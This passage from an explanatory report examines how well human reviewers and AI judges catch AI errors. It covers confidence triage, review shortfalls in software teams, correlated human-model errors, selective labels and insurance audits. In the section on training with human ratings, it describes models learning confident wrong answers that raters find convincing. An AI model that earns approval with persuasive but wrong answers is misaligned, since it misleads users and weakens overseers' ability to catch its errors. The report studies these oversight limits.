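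It also gives no guarantee about the items the AI leaves unsettled. In Jung and colleagues' system, these go to stronger models, and if every model is unsure, nobody judges them. When the researchers collected several human opinions on each chatbot comparison, 90.2 percent of people agreed with the majority on the settled items and 81.5 percent on the unsettled ones. Some unsettled items may resemble the holiday homes with few bidders, where an extra opinion adds little because there is no clear answer.

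### Other models often get the uncertain items first

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), an AI judge first assesses the answer to a factual question from memory. If it is unsure, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still unsure, it flags the answer for human review. With an error limit of 20 percent, one mid-sized judge settled about 45 percent of a set of trivia answers without searching. The study didn't carry out the human review, so it doesn't show whether people could have done better.

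A judge that searches the web probably leaves people mostly the items on which the web has no clear answer. The people in Jain and colleagues' study worked mainly by searching the web, so they might add much less if they worked after such a judge.

In Li and colleagues' system, a model called JEV sends its uncertain cases to GPT-6 rather than to people. GPT-6 costs about 277 times as much per judgment. JEV referred 25 percent of the pairs in an ordinary test of preferences and 74 percent in a harder test of correctness. On the harder test, the two models together were as accurate as GPT-6 alone and cost a quarter less.

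Having people check GPT-6's low-confidence answers catches its mistakes only if its confidence is low when it is wrong. On preference questions, 25 to 41 percent of its errors, depending on the test, came with a confidence of 0.9 or more, so people who were sent only the answers below 0.9 would never see those errors. On long passages of prose with no reference text to check against, every language model Li and colleagues tested did little better than chance, but its confidence stayed high.

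*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found the same problem in chatbots that answered legal questions. ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in 6.7 percent of all cases, Perplexity in 15.0 percent and Meta AI in 31.7 percent. In *K-Bench* (2026), AI judges of work by scientific software agents reported confidence below 0.7 in only 72 of 4,806 assessments, so a rule with that threshold would send 1.5 percent of the assessments to people. The small number might mean that the judges made few mistakes, or that they rarely reported low confidence when they were wrong.

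Setting the threshold on labelled examples can correct for scores that are consistently too high, but it helps little when a judge is most confident on the items it gets wrong. Any threshold that catches those items also sends most of the items it gets right to human review. Li and colleagues recommend testing thresholds on about 100 examples from the user's own work and choosing cautiously, as Jung and colleagues do. In their data, this cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45 percent to about 5 percent.

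### When reviewers cannot keep up

Even if a model refers the right items, people need time to review them. Software companies are already short of that time. A developer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change becomes part of the program. AI has made writing these changes much faster.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. By then, the company had labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as written by AI.

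| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Based on these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

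Reviewers also commented on a smaller share of the pull requests they reviewed. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve silently after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, or without reading at all, and the company's records don't show which.

AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to go from a person's first review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company caught up by letting more changes through with AI review and automatic approval, not by reviewing faster. Changes that received written human comments remained slower than before the rush.

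*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a less general decline in human review in open-source AI projects. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the study weighted contributors equally. Review fell most for the contributors the study calls fleet operators, from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. The shortage of review in these projects may be concentrated among the people who automate most.

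Neither study shows that people ended up with the harder changes. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13 percent used it to decide which pull requests to review first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that this decision should take into account the chance of an error, how much harm it could do, whether a reviewer can fix it, and how long the review would take.

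### Why few reversals do not prove that the code is good

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers would probably have reversed more changes if AI had been adding many obvious faults, so this is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

But a code change is reversed only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. The reversal rate therefore leaves out undiscovered security holes and code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. When fewer people read the code, they may also notice fewer of its faults, so the rate could stay low partly because review has become weaker.

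Developers may also prefer to write a repair. Bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6-fold, while pull requests overall grew 1.8-fold. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes were for old or new faults. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is evidence against a wave of immediate repairs, but the test would not detect damage that appeared later.

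The estimated number of faulty changes reversed per developer rose 1.4-fold, even though they made up a smaller share of all changes. To measure what the reduced review missed, the company would have to examine a random sample of the changes that no person had read.

### How closely this resembles housing

People who review AI answers differ from the investors in Raymond's study in what they know, how they get their cases and what they earn.

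The main weakness in the analogy with housing is that human investors can know things the model doesn't. They can beat a good model by seeing a bathroom or hearing a road, but the raters in Jain and colleagues' study had the same sentence as the AI and the same web to search. In Raymond's equations, someone who sees only the recorded features can never beat a perfect model that uses them. The raters did better on the referred sentences because the AI was far from perfect and made some mistakes that people didn't share. As models improve, the raters' advantage should shrink, but investors who visit houses may keep theirs.

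Investors can walk away from a house that is too difficult to value, whereas Jain and colleagues asked raters to avoid skipping sentences and counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. The raters received sentences based on the AI's confidence, without regard to which ones people were good at. The success of investors who specialise would therefore be weak evidence of how well such raters do.

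Pay seems to matter less, at least in the short run. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 percent of their ratings were correct. Unaided accuracy on the referred sentences rose from 67.3 to 68.9 percent, which could easily be chance. It rose more on the sentences the AI got wrong, from 61.4 to 67.1 percent, though that gain was barely statistically significant. The bonus did not stop people from following the AI's mistaken verdicts. But a small bonus can't reproduce the risk of losing money on a house, and it doesn't remove poor judges from the work as repeated losses might.

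Some reviewers have information that the model lacks. A developer may remember that an important customer relies on an odd, undocumented feature, and would see that a sensible-looking change will break it. Drawing on that knowledge is much more like visiting a house than checking a sentence against the web is. Triage by the model's confidence can easily miss such a change, because that confidence doesn't reflect facts missing from the model's training data and prompt.

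## Measurements of shared errors between people and models

Unlike an investor who visits a house, many people who review AI answers have no information that the model lacks. They can still be useful if they and the model make mistakes on different items.

Call the model's error rate *a*, the person's error rate *b*, and the correlation between their errors *r*. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated. If the person and the model are equally accurate, it is 1 when they always err on the same items. The chance that both are wrong about an item is

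P(both wrong) = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

The term *ab* is the chance that both are wrong if their errors are unrelated, and the rest comes from the correlation. If the person and the model are each wrong 20 percent of the time, *ab* is 4 percent and the square root is 16 percent. The table shows the results for 100 items.

| Correlation | Both wrong | Only the model wrong | Only the person wrong | Both right |
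|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 72 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

A correlation of 0.5 halves both the number of the model's mistakes that the person could correct and the number of its correct answers that the person could spoil. If the person's answer replaces the model's, the correlation makes no difference, and 20 items are wrong either way. The correlation matters when somebody uses the disagreements, for example by checking every disputed item more closely. If that always settles the dispute correctly, 4 errors remain when the correlation is 0 and 12 when it is 0.5.

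Researchers often measure overlap with Cohen's kappa, a statistic for how much two raters agree beyond chance. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues applied it to whether two decision-makers are right or wrong about the same items, and called the result error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items on which both raters are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. In the middle row of the table, observed agreement is 84 percent and expected agreement is 68 percent, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Kappa subtracts expected agreement because two raters who are each right 95 percent of the time will agree on about 90 percent of items even if their errors are unrelated. Kappa equals *r* when the two raters are equally accurate and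 is closer to zero when they aren't.

Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition networks made very similar errors to one another. The networks' errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance.

### What overlap does to a review queue

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs. A triage rule accepts 800, including 16 errors, and refers the other 200, including 60 errors. Assume any output the reviewer objects to gets a careful second look, so false alarms take time but add no errors.

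In both cases, the company starts with 76 errors and pays for 200 reviews. A reviewer who misses 20 percent of the 60 referred errors removes 48 and leaves 12, which makes 28 with the 16 that nobody saw. A reviewer who misses 70 percent removes 18 and leaves 42, for a total of 58.

The triage rule worked equally well both times, putting 60 of the 76 errors in a fifth of the outputs. The difference might not show in the reviewers' overall accuracy either. In the table above, the person is wrong on 20 percent of all items whatever the correlation, but misses 20 percent of the model's mistakes when the correlation is 0 and 60 percent when it is 0.5.

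### People and models on the same items

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant measurement in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They gave 3,957 items to people and AI models. The tasks resemble overseeing AI, such as spotting a model's lies, unsafe plans by AI agents, factual errors and bias. The 416 human raters came from a recruitment website, and the most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer.

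People were right on 62.5 percent of the items and Anthropic's model Sonnet on 65.3 percent. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 13 percent of items, but both were wrong on 22 percent. People missed 63 percent of Sonnet's mistakes, which is close to the miss rate of the worse of the two reviewers in the example.

The study's design could make the overlap look larger than it would be in practice. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70 percent, and used non-specialist raters. They also accepted answer keys that might be wrong on up to 10 percent of items. If the key is wrong and both the person and the model are right, their answers count as a shared error.

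Mixing easy and hard items also produces some correlation by itself. Suppose people and a model each err on 5 percent of easy items and 35 percent of hard ones, and their errors are unrelated within each kind. With equal numbers of both kinds, each errs on 20 percent of items overall, but they are both wrong on 6.25 percent, rather than the 4 percent expected if their errors were unrelated overall. The correlation between their errors is about 0.14.

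People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of the items, and the reverse was true on 15.5 percent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78 percent accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried to approach that figure with rules based on how confident the people and the model were. They tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help for the raters. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the more accurate source alone. Shared errors were only part of the problem, because people could have corrected more than a third of Sonnet's mistakes if the rules had identified which answers to replace.

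Overlap was smaller in a study of photographs that people might submit in a consumer dispute or insurance claim. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) paired 200 real photographs of things like dented cars and spoiled food with 1,200 AI-generated imitations. In the study, 136 members of the public and four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, tried to tell which were real.

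People and models made different kinds of mistakes. The models never called a real photograph fake but missed many of the fakes, while people made both kinds of error. People wrongly rejected about half of the real receipts, often because of creases and crooked text. The best model was right about 90 percent of the receipts, real and fake. But all four models accepted a fake picture of burnt toast served with freshly cut tomatoes. One participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes.

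*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) found almost no overlap when two specially trained models and a panel of 48 experts assessed 89 management research pitches. The table compares the three studies.

| Items judged | Correlation between people and a model | Correlation between two models |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety tasks (Shi and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.60 |
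| Real and fake photographs (Tan and colleagues) | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.66 to 0.84 |
| Research pitches (*LLMs learn scientific taste*) | about 0.03 | not reported |

People whose errors correlate only weakly with a model's can still be poor reviewers. Someone who answers by tossing a coin makes errors unrelated to the model's but adds no information. The experts' majority vote was right on 37 of the 89 pitches, and the models were right on 56. The experts were right on 13 of the 33 pitches the models got wrong, but wrong on 32 of the 56 the models got right. Letting the experts decide every pitch would have lowered accuracy from 63 to 42 percent. With only 89 pitches, the true correlation could easily be 0.2.

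Random slips may also explain part of the difference between the other two studies. Tan and colleagues collected only a few human judgments per photograph, so individuals' careless mistakes weaken the correlation with any model. Shi and colleagues used majority votes, which remove some of these mistakes.

### Different tasks, different overlap

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) suggests that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for models, and vice versa. People did worst on logical deduction, which the 18 models almost always got right. The models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Across 19 types of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. But people and models answered different sets of questions, all written to make models fail, so the result is a poor guide to the mistakes a model makes in ordinary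 use.

In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of 200 Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 18 percent of the puzzles that all three human attempts missed and 47 percent of those that all three got right. But puzzles that are hard for people need not be hard for a strong model, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles that every human attempt missed. For human review, it would be more useful to know how often people could solve the puzzles that GPT-5.6 Sol missed.

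People and models shared errors much more often in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which tested everyday reasoning with fill-in-the-blank problems. Changing a problem's framing could lead both people and language models to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and format, one model's answers matched individual participants' answers about as closely as the participants' answers matched one another. At least on those problems, a human reviewer would be little better than a second copy of that model at checking its reasoning.

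These results differ too much for a correlation from one kind of work to be used to plan review of another. The photographs and the everyday problems also suggest why they differ. People had experience of kitchens that the models didn't apply to the toast, but on the fill-in-the-blank problems, people and models both seem to have relied on similar patterns in language.

### When combining two judgments helps

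If one judge is much better than the other, even a modest correlation can make the weaker one useless. This is easiest to see with numerical estimates. Suppose the better judge's errors typically have size *s* and the weaker judge's have size *t*. Averaging in a little of the weaker estimate reduces the error only if

*r* < *s*/*t*

If a model is typically off by $20,000 and an appraiser by $40,000, adding the appraiser's estimate to the model's improves accuracy only when the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. At a correlation of 0.2, the best weighted average gives the appraiser's estimate a weight of about 14 percent and reduces the typical error to about $19,100, which may not justify the appraiser's fee. When two judges are equally accurate, combining their estimates can reduce the error at any correlation below 1.

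Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2022) derived a similar condition for people and neural networks that classify images. They found that combining the two can be more accurate than either alone if the difference in their accuracy isn't too large. The more correlated their confidence in the possible answers is, the smaller that difference has to be.

These results assume that someone combines the judgments sensibly. Amin and colleagues show that the right conclusion depends heavily on whether two warnings are independent. Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy patients. Based on one flag alone, the chance that a patient has the disease is 6.5 percent. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83 percent. If they always flag the same patients, it stays at 6.5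 percent because the second flag adds no information. A doctor who wrongly assumes that the errors are independent could therefore treat a patient who is probably healthy.

Amin and colleagues measure overlap in information as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the AI uses 30 clues and the person has 20 of them, the overlap is 0.67. In their model, the double counting described earlier makes a weak AI's advice harmful only when the overlap is above 0.5.

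In one of their illustrations, the overlap is 0.67 and a person working alone has an expected squared error of 0.50. Advice from an AI with half as much information as the person raises the error to 0.51. Advice from an AI with equal information lowers it to 0.48. If the AI has 1.4 times as much information, its advice lowers the person's error to 0.46, but the AI alone would have an error of 0.42.

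Amin and colleagues also argue that better models don't necessarily overlap less with people. They assume that a model picks up clues at random, so when it learns more from the same sources, people already know about the same proportion of the new clues as of the old ones. That proportion changes when the model gets a new kind of data, such as photographs of a house's interior, or when people start looking at different things. They have no data on how large the overlap is in any workplace.

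### A second AI as the reviewer

Reviewers short of time may ask another AI system to check the first one's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how independent such a check would be. They measured how often two models give the same wrong answer, whereas kappa counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even when the answers differ.

On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33 percent of the time. On another set, with more answers to choose from, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. A reviewer who looks for errors only where two models disagree would therefore miss about six in 10 of the first set's questions that both models got wrong.

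Models from the same company made more similar errors, but using models from different companies does not reliably avoid shared errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after accounting for company and, where known, design.

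*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure that accounts for the probability a model gives to each answer. It also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend. When a key is wrong, good models tend to agree on the right answer and are marked as making the same mistake. These questions make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors because it makes fewer real ones. But this is unlikely to explain why weaker models also agree so often.

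Shared errors also distort an AI judge's scores. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the judge knows the answers to 80. The judge is wrong about 15 of the 40 questions the model missed. On nine of those, both give the same wrong answer, so the judge marks the model correct. The judge is also wrong about five questions the model got right, and marks those answers as errors. The model therefore scores 64 instead of 60. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models in this way and underrated more accurate ones. A company that uses an AI judge to compare a new model with the old one could miss an improvement if the new model is more accurate than the judge.

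Using several models helps less than one might expect, because their errors overlap. In Tan and colleagues' study, 38.8 percent of the fake photographs were missed by all four models. If each model had caught the average share of fakes and their errors had been unrelated, that figure would have been only 9.9 percent. Some of the overlap comes from mixing crude fakes with good ones, and some from the models' shared tendency to label photographs as real. Whatever the cause, a court or an insurer that used all four models would have much less protection than it might assume.

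*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models, including GPT-4o, on 568 forecasting questions. This figure is harder to interpret because Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The same outcome enters every forecaster's error, so cautious forecasters will have highly correlated errors even if their opinions are unrelated, and two people who always said 50 percent would have a correlation of 1.

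Adding people to an AI system can help more than adding a second AI system, even when the people aren't especially good at the task. On the items Shi and colleagues held out for testing, always choosing correctly between Sonnet's answer and that of Google's Gemini would have given 74.9 percent accuracy. Always choosing correctly between people's answers and those of either model would have given 78 to 79 percent.

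### When both lack the same fact

A reviewer and a model will make the same mistake if both lack the fact that would settle the question. Suppose an AI system summarises a contract from a scanned file with a page missing. Even a careful reviewer who compares the summary with the same file may find nothing wrong, and a second AI system given that file would do no better.

When reviewers miss a model's errors because they lack information, access to another source would help, but more skill or time would not. An organisation can find out how often this happens by giving reviewers the complete records for a sample of items and comparing their mistakes with those they made without the records. If the reviewers now catch the model's errors, the problem was missing information. If they don't, they were probably reasoning the same way as the model, or the task was too hard.

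### Training on human approval

Training a chatbot on people's ratings removes errors that people notice, but it is much less effective at removing errors that people find convincing. It may encourage those errors, because a confident wrong answer can earn a better rating than an admission of doubt.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which raters would notice 70. Training removes 60 of those 70 and none of the other 30. The model now makes 40 errors, and the same raters would notice only 10 of them. Their catch rate has fallen from 70 to 25 percent, although their ability hasn't changed.

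In this example, human review still helps, and the company is better off than before the training, but it might mistakenly keep relying on the old catch rate. Shi and colleagues mention a similar concern, that people with limited time can give high ratings to answers that merely look good. None of the comparisons above isolates this effect. Researchers could measure it by having people check the same model's answers from before and after training on ratings, and comparing the share of errors they miss.

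Models may also pick up human mistakes from ordinary text, before anyone rates their answers. Spiro compared how much people and models overestimated the chance of events in five subject areas. On questions settled before ChatGPT's release, the two sets of overestimates had a correlation of 0.87. This fits the idea that models learned some human biases from their training data, but five subject areas are too few to establish it.

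### Seeing the model's answer first

People who see the model's answer before making up their minds may adopt its mistakes. In Shi and colleagues' study, some raters saw up to three answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short explanation. Raters without these suggestions were right on 36.7 percent of the items that Sonnet had got wrong when answering by itself, while raters with them were right on 20.6 percent. Accuracy on the items that Sonnet had got right was 7.3 points higher with the suggestions, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 percent.

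A company that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude the suggestions were harmless. In the queue of 1,000 outputs, the same change in catch rate would raise the errors left from about 54 to 64. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared the groups as they found them and did not establish that the suggestions caused the drop. But the drop is similar to what happened when the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study saw an AI rater's reasoning and verdict.

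Offering raters alternatives did not solve the problem. On a test of lying models, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer may have come with a more convincing explanation.

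Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) studied decisions with much more at stake. In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, they tracked Zillow's published estimates and home sales in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. Comparing estimates with prices would not show whether one influenced the other, because a good house has both a high estimate and a high price. They therefore used three changes Zillow made to its formula in 2019, which abruptly changed the estimates for houses that had not themselves changed.

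When the estimate before listing was 1 percent higher, sellers asked for 0.73 percent more. On a $300,000 house, a $3,000 increase in the Zestimate added about $2,200 to the asking price. The effect was 0.58 percent when the researchers looked only at the weeks around each change in the formula. Owners know a great deal about their houses that Zillow doesn't, but their asking prices still followed most of the change in the estimate.

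The asking price is therefore a poor independent check on the estimate. Zillow also updates its estimate in response to the asking price, which brings the two figures closer together. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because it partly results from each figure's influence on the other.

Buyers seem less easily influenced. Among houses with the same asking price, a 1 percent higher estimate raised the sale price by only 0.08 percent, or about $240 on the same house. In a check that left out one of the formula changes, the effect was 0.05 percent and could have been zero. These figures exclude any effect the estimate has on the sale price by changing the asking price, so its total effect may be larger.

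### Why errors in Zillow's estimates fade

Errors in Zillow's estimates could keep spreading, because an estimate that is too high raises asking prices, which Zillow uses to value other houses. Fu and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 houses by making the estimates 20 percent too high on average. Prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks.

The error fades because people pass on only part of it. If 73 percent of an error reached asking prices and Zillow based its estimates only on those prices, a 20 percent error would shrink to 14.6 percent, then 10.7, then 7.8. Much less of the error reaches sale prices, so it fades faster. Errors on individual houses also tend to cancel out when Zillow averages over many comparable homes.

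Fu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when buyers in some zip codes unexpectedly paid more relative to asking prices than buyers in others. Between May and August 2020, asking prices in those zip codes were 4 to 5 percent higher than in the others. By the autumn, the estimated gap was 2 to 3 percent and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This is consistent with the gap fading, but the estimates are too imprecise to show how quickly. The initial change in prices also came from buyers, not from an error by Zillow.

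Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, are more worried. They agree that a mistake about a particular house gradually fades, but they fear that the algorithm will appear more accurate than it is because sale prices move toward its estimates. People will then rely on it more, which moves prices further toward the estimates and makes the algorithm look even more accurate.

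Malik and Manzoor estimate that when the Zestimate changes, sale prices move by about 15 percent as much. Suppose a renovated house is worth $340,000 and the estimate is $300,000. At that rate the house sells for $334,000, and the measured error is $34,000 instead of $40,000. If buyers and sellers relied on the estimate completely, the measured error would be zero and the owner would lose $40,000. In Malik and Manzoor's theory, the market can eventually reach this extreme if nobody corrects the algorithm's confidence. Reliance is now far below that level, and their data support the theory's assumptions but do not test its prediction.

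Both studies imply that errors fade only while people bring in information of their own. Home buyers do this when they visit the house. Reviewers who accept an AI's rating of a sentence add no information, and if a company then uses their ratings to train the next version, the error can survive unchanged. The housing result is therefore only mildly reassuring about human review of AI outputs.

People with experience and a record to protect may better resist a model's influence. Spiro examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The site's forecasts moved toward language models' predictions, but movement toward the true outcome could explain this. After accounting for that, the remaining influence was not statistically significant, though the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.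 The site's combined forecasts were also much more accurate than the models', so its users had little reason to copy the models.

### Testing whether people add information

An organisation can measure how much its reviewers' errors overlap with its model's. It can have reviewers judge a sample of items with known answers, without seeing the model's answers, and count how many of the model's mistakes they catch. It can then repeat the test with the model's answers visible. If the catch rate falls, seeing the answers is making the reviewers less useful.

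The sample needs to include enough of the model's mistakes to measure the reviewers' catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 48 of 60 mistakes, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 68 to 88 percent. Where possible, the right answers should come from something like a biopsy, a sale or a program that runs or crashes, because a panel of people may make the same mistakes as the reviewers.

Rohan Alur, Manish Raghavan and Devavrat Shah (2024) proposed a direct test of whether people have information that a model lacks. They group items that the model can't distinguish, then check whether people's judgments predict which items in a group turn out better. If so, those judgments must contain information that the model isn't using.

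Of the hundred houses with identical records, the fifty renovated ones are worth $340,000 each and the rest $260,000, and the model predicts $300,000 for all of them. Suppose a visitor picks out 50 as better than average, and 40 of these are renovated. The visitor's picks are worth $324,000 on average and the others $276,000. To test whether luck explains this $48,000 gap, a researcher can shuffle the visitor's choices among the hundred houses many times and count how often a gap that large appears, which here would be almost never.

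The test also shows how to use the visitor's judgment. Predicting $324,000 for the houses the visitor picked and $276,000 for the others lowers the typical error from $40,000 to $32,000. This can work even if the visitor is less accurate than the model. Someone who recognises every renovation but values each house $50,000 too high has larger errors than the model, so a reader comparing only accuracy would discard their judgment, even though it would easily pass the test and contains useful information.

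Written answers are harder to group than houses because a language model rarely finds two of them identical. A company could instead group answers by the model's verdict and approximate confidence. Reviewers might then pass because they reason better about the same facts rather than know more facts. A better model could remove that advantage, so it would be worth asking reviewers who pass what they noticed.

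## Records of errors among the cases no person checks

A company that reviews only referred items has a detailed record of its model's mistakes on those items and almost no record of its mistakes on the rest. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) avoided this by checking both kinds. An AI system had labelled a set of records and marked 38 of its labels as low-confidence. Human auditors removed 31 of the 38. This showed that the low-confidence marks were useful, but not how many of the other labels were wrong, so the auditors also read 293 records chosen at random. They removed about 4 percent of the labels on those records and found that the system had left out a larger share of the labels that belonged.

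Errors in unflagged records can also cause most of the bias in a study's results. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports an audit of 650 LinkedIn records that the AI model Qwen had sorted into flagged and unflagged. The model had wrongly flagged 14 records and wrongly passed over 73, which someone checking only flagged records would never have seen. Misses of this kind accounted for an estimated 91 percent of the bias in the final statistics, with a 90 percent range from 57 to 99.

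### Outcomes that nobody observes

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only by granting bail. If a model would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done. The known outcomes come from people the judges released, who are not a random sample of defendants.

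In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering the same problem at a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether the officer or the model was right when the officer approved a loan that the model would have rejected, but there were no such records for loans that the officer rejected and the model would have approved.

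Suppose a model would approve 600 applicants. Officers approved 500 of them, of whom 25 defaulted, and rejected the other 100. If none of those 100 would have defaulted, the default rate among the model's approvals is 4.2 percent, and if all of them would have, it is 20.8 percent. An officer may have rejected them for something unrecorded, such as an evasive answer in an interview, so they may not have behaved like approved applicants with the same recorded features. When decision-makers see more than the algorithm does, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range of possible results.

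Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solve this problem with a method called contraction, which uses differences between judges. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to return. A researcher can have the model pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. If 6 of those 10 failed to return, the remaining 80 include 12 failures, two fewer than the strict judge's 80. Every outcome in this comparison is known. Contraction cannot test a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge does.

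When cases are triaged, comparing people's accuracy with the machine's is also misleading, because they judge different items. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right on about 92 percent of the sentences it settled, and people's majority vote was right on 71 percent of those it referred to them. A manager who saw only these two figures might dismiss the people, although they did better than the AI on the referred sentences.

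Checking AI outputs is easier than studying bail in one respect. A company can usually pay someone to check an accepted answer, but a researcher cannot find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### Life insurance without a medical exam

Life insurers already pay for such checks. American applicants traditionally had a medical exam and gave samples for laboratory tests. Since 2012, insurers have used "accelerated underwriting", which lets some applicants skip both if their application, prescription history and other records look good enough. In Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025) of 30 insurers, an average of 59 percent of applications were eligible for a faster route. About 12 percent were eligible for a decision with no human underwriter.

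Insurers cannot rely on counting deaths, because most of these policies are recent and the customers are relatively young and healthy. Many instead use random holdouts, picking some eligible applicants at random and requiring the full tests before making an offer. Others use post-issue audits, reading the customer's medical records after selling the policy.

Seeman and Herzog (2024), in *Accelerated Underwriting*, combined 11 years of random checks on more than 33,000 people in 30 programmes. Both work for Munich Re, a company that insures insurers. They left out targeted audits, such as checks on customers of a problematic sales agent. Targeted audits catch more mistakes per check but cannot show how common mistakes are overall.

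In 81 percent of cases, the fuller evidence supported the same risk class as the fast decision. Seeman and Herzog estimate the effect of the other 19 percent as mortality slippage, meaning the extra deaths an insurer should expect because the fast route put people in the wrong class. Slippage was 12 percent in the random holdouts and 15 percent in the post-issue audits.

Full-testing results from the holdouts differed from the fast decision more often than audit results did, but the differences implied fewer extra deaths. According to Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*, a laboratory test often reveals high cholesterol or a slightly worse weight, which changes the risk class by a step or two. Holdouts also identified many more people who deserved a better class. Medical records more often reveal an undisclosed illness or a drug problem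 that would have led the insurer to refuse coverage. Full testing therefore misses some of the same problems as the fast route, and an insurer that relied on holdouts alone would not know about those errors.

People can also drop out of a holdout. Seeman and Herzog put the average withdrawal rate at 10 percent, and Munich Re suspects that applicants who have misstated their health are the most likely to leave. Suppose an insurer picks 1,000 people, 100 withdraw, and tests find a serious undisclosed illness in 18 of the other 900. The apparent rate is 2 percent, but if 30 of those who withdrew also had such an illness, the true rate is 4.8 percent.

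Estimates of slippage vary widely between insurers. The *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report* (Klein and Li 2023), written for the Society of Actuaries, gives estimates from 15 companies, based on random holdouts, that averaged 17 percent and ranged from −4 to 70 percent. In Gen Re's later survey, about two thirds of insurers put their slippage between 6 and 15 percent. Some of this variation is probably real, since companies accept different applicants, but small samples must account for some of it too.

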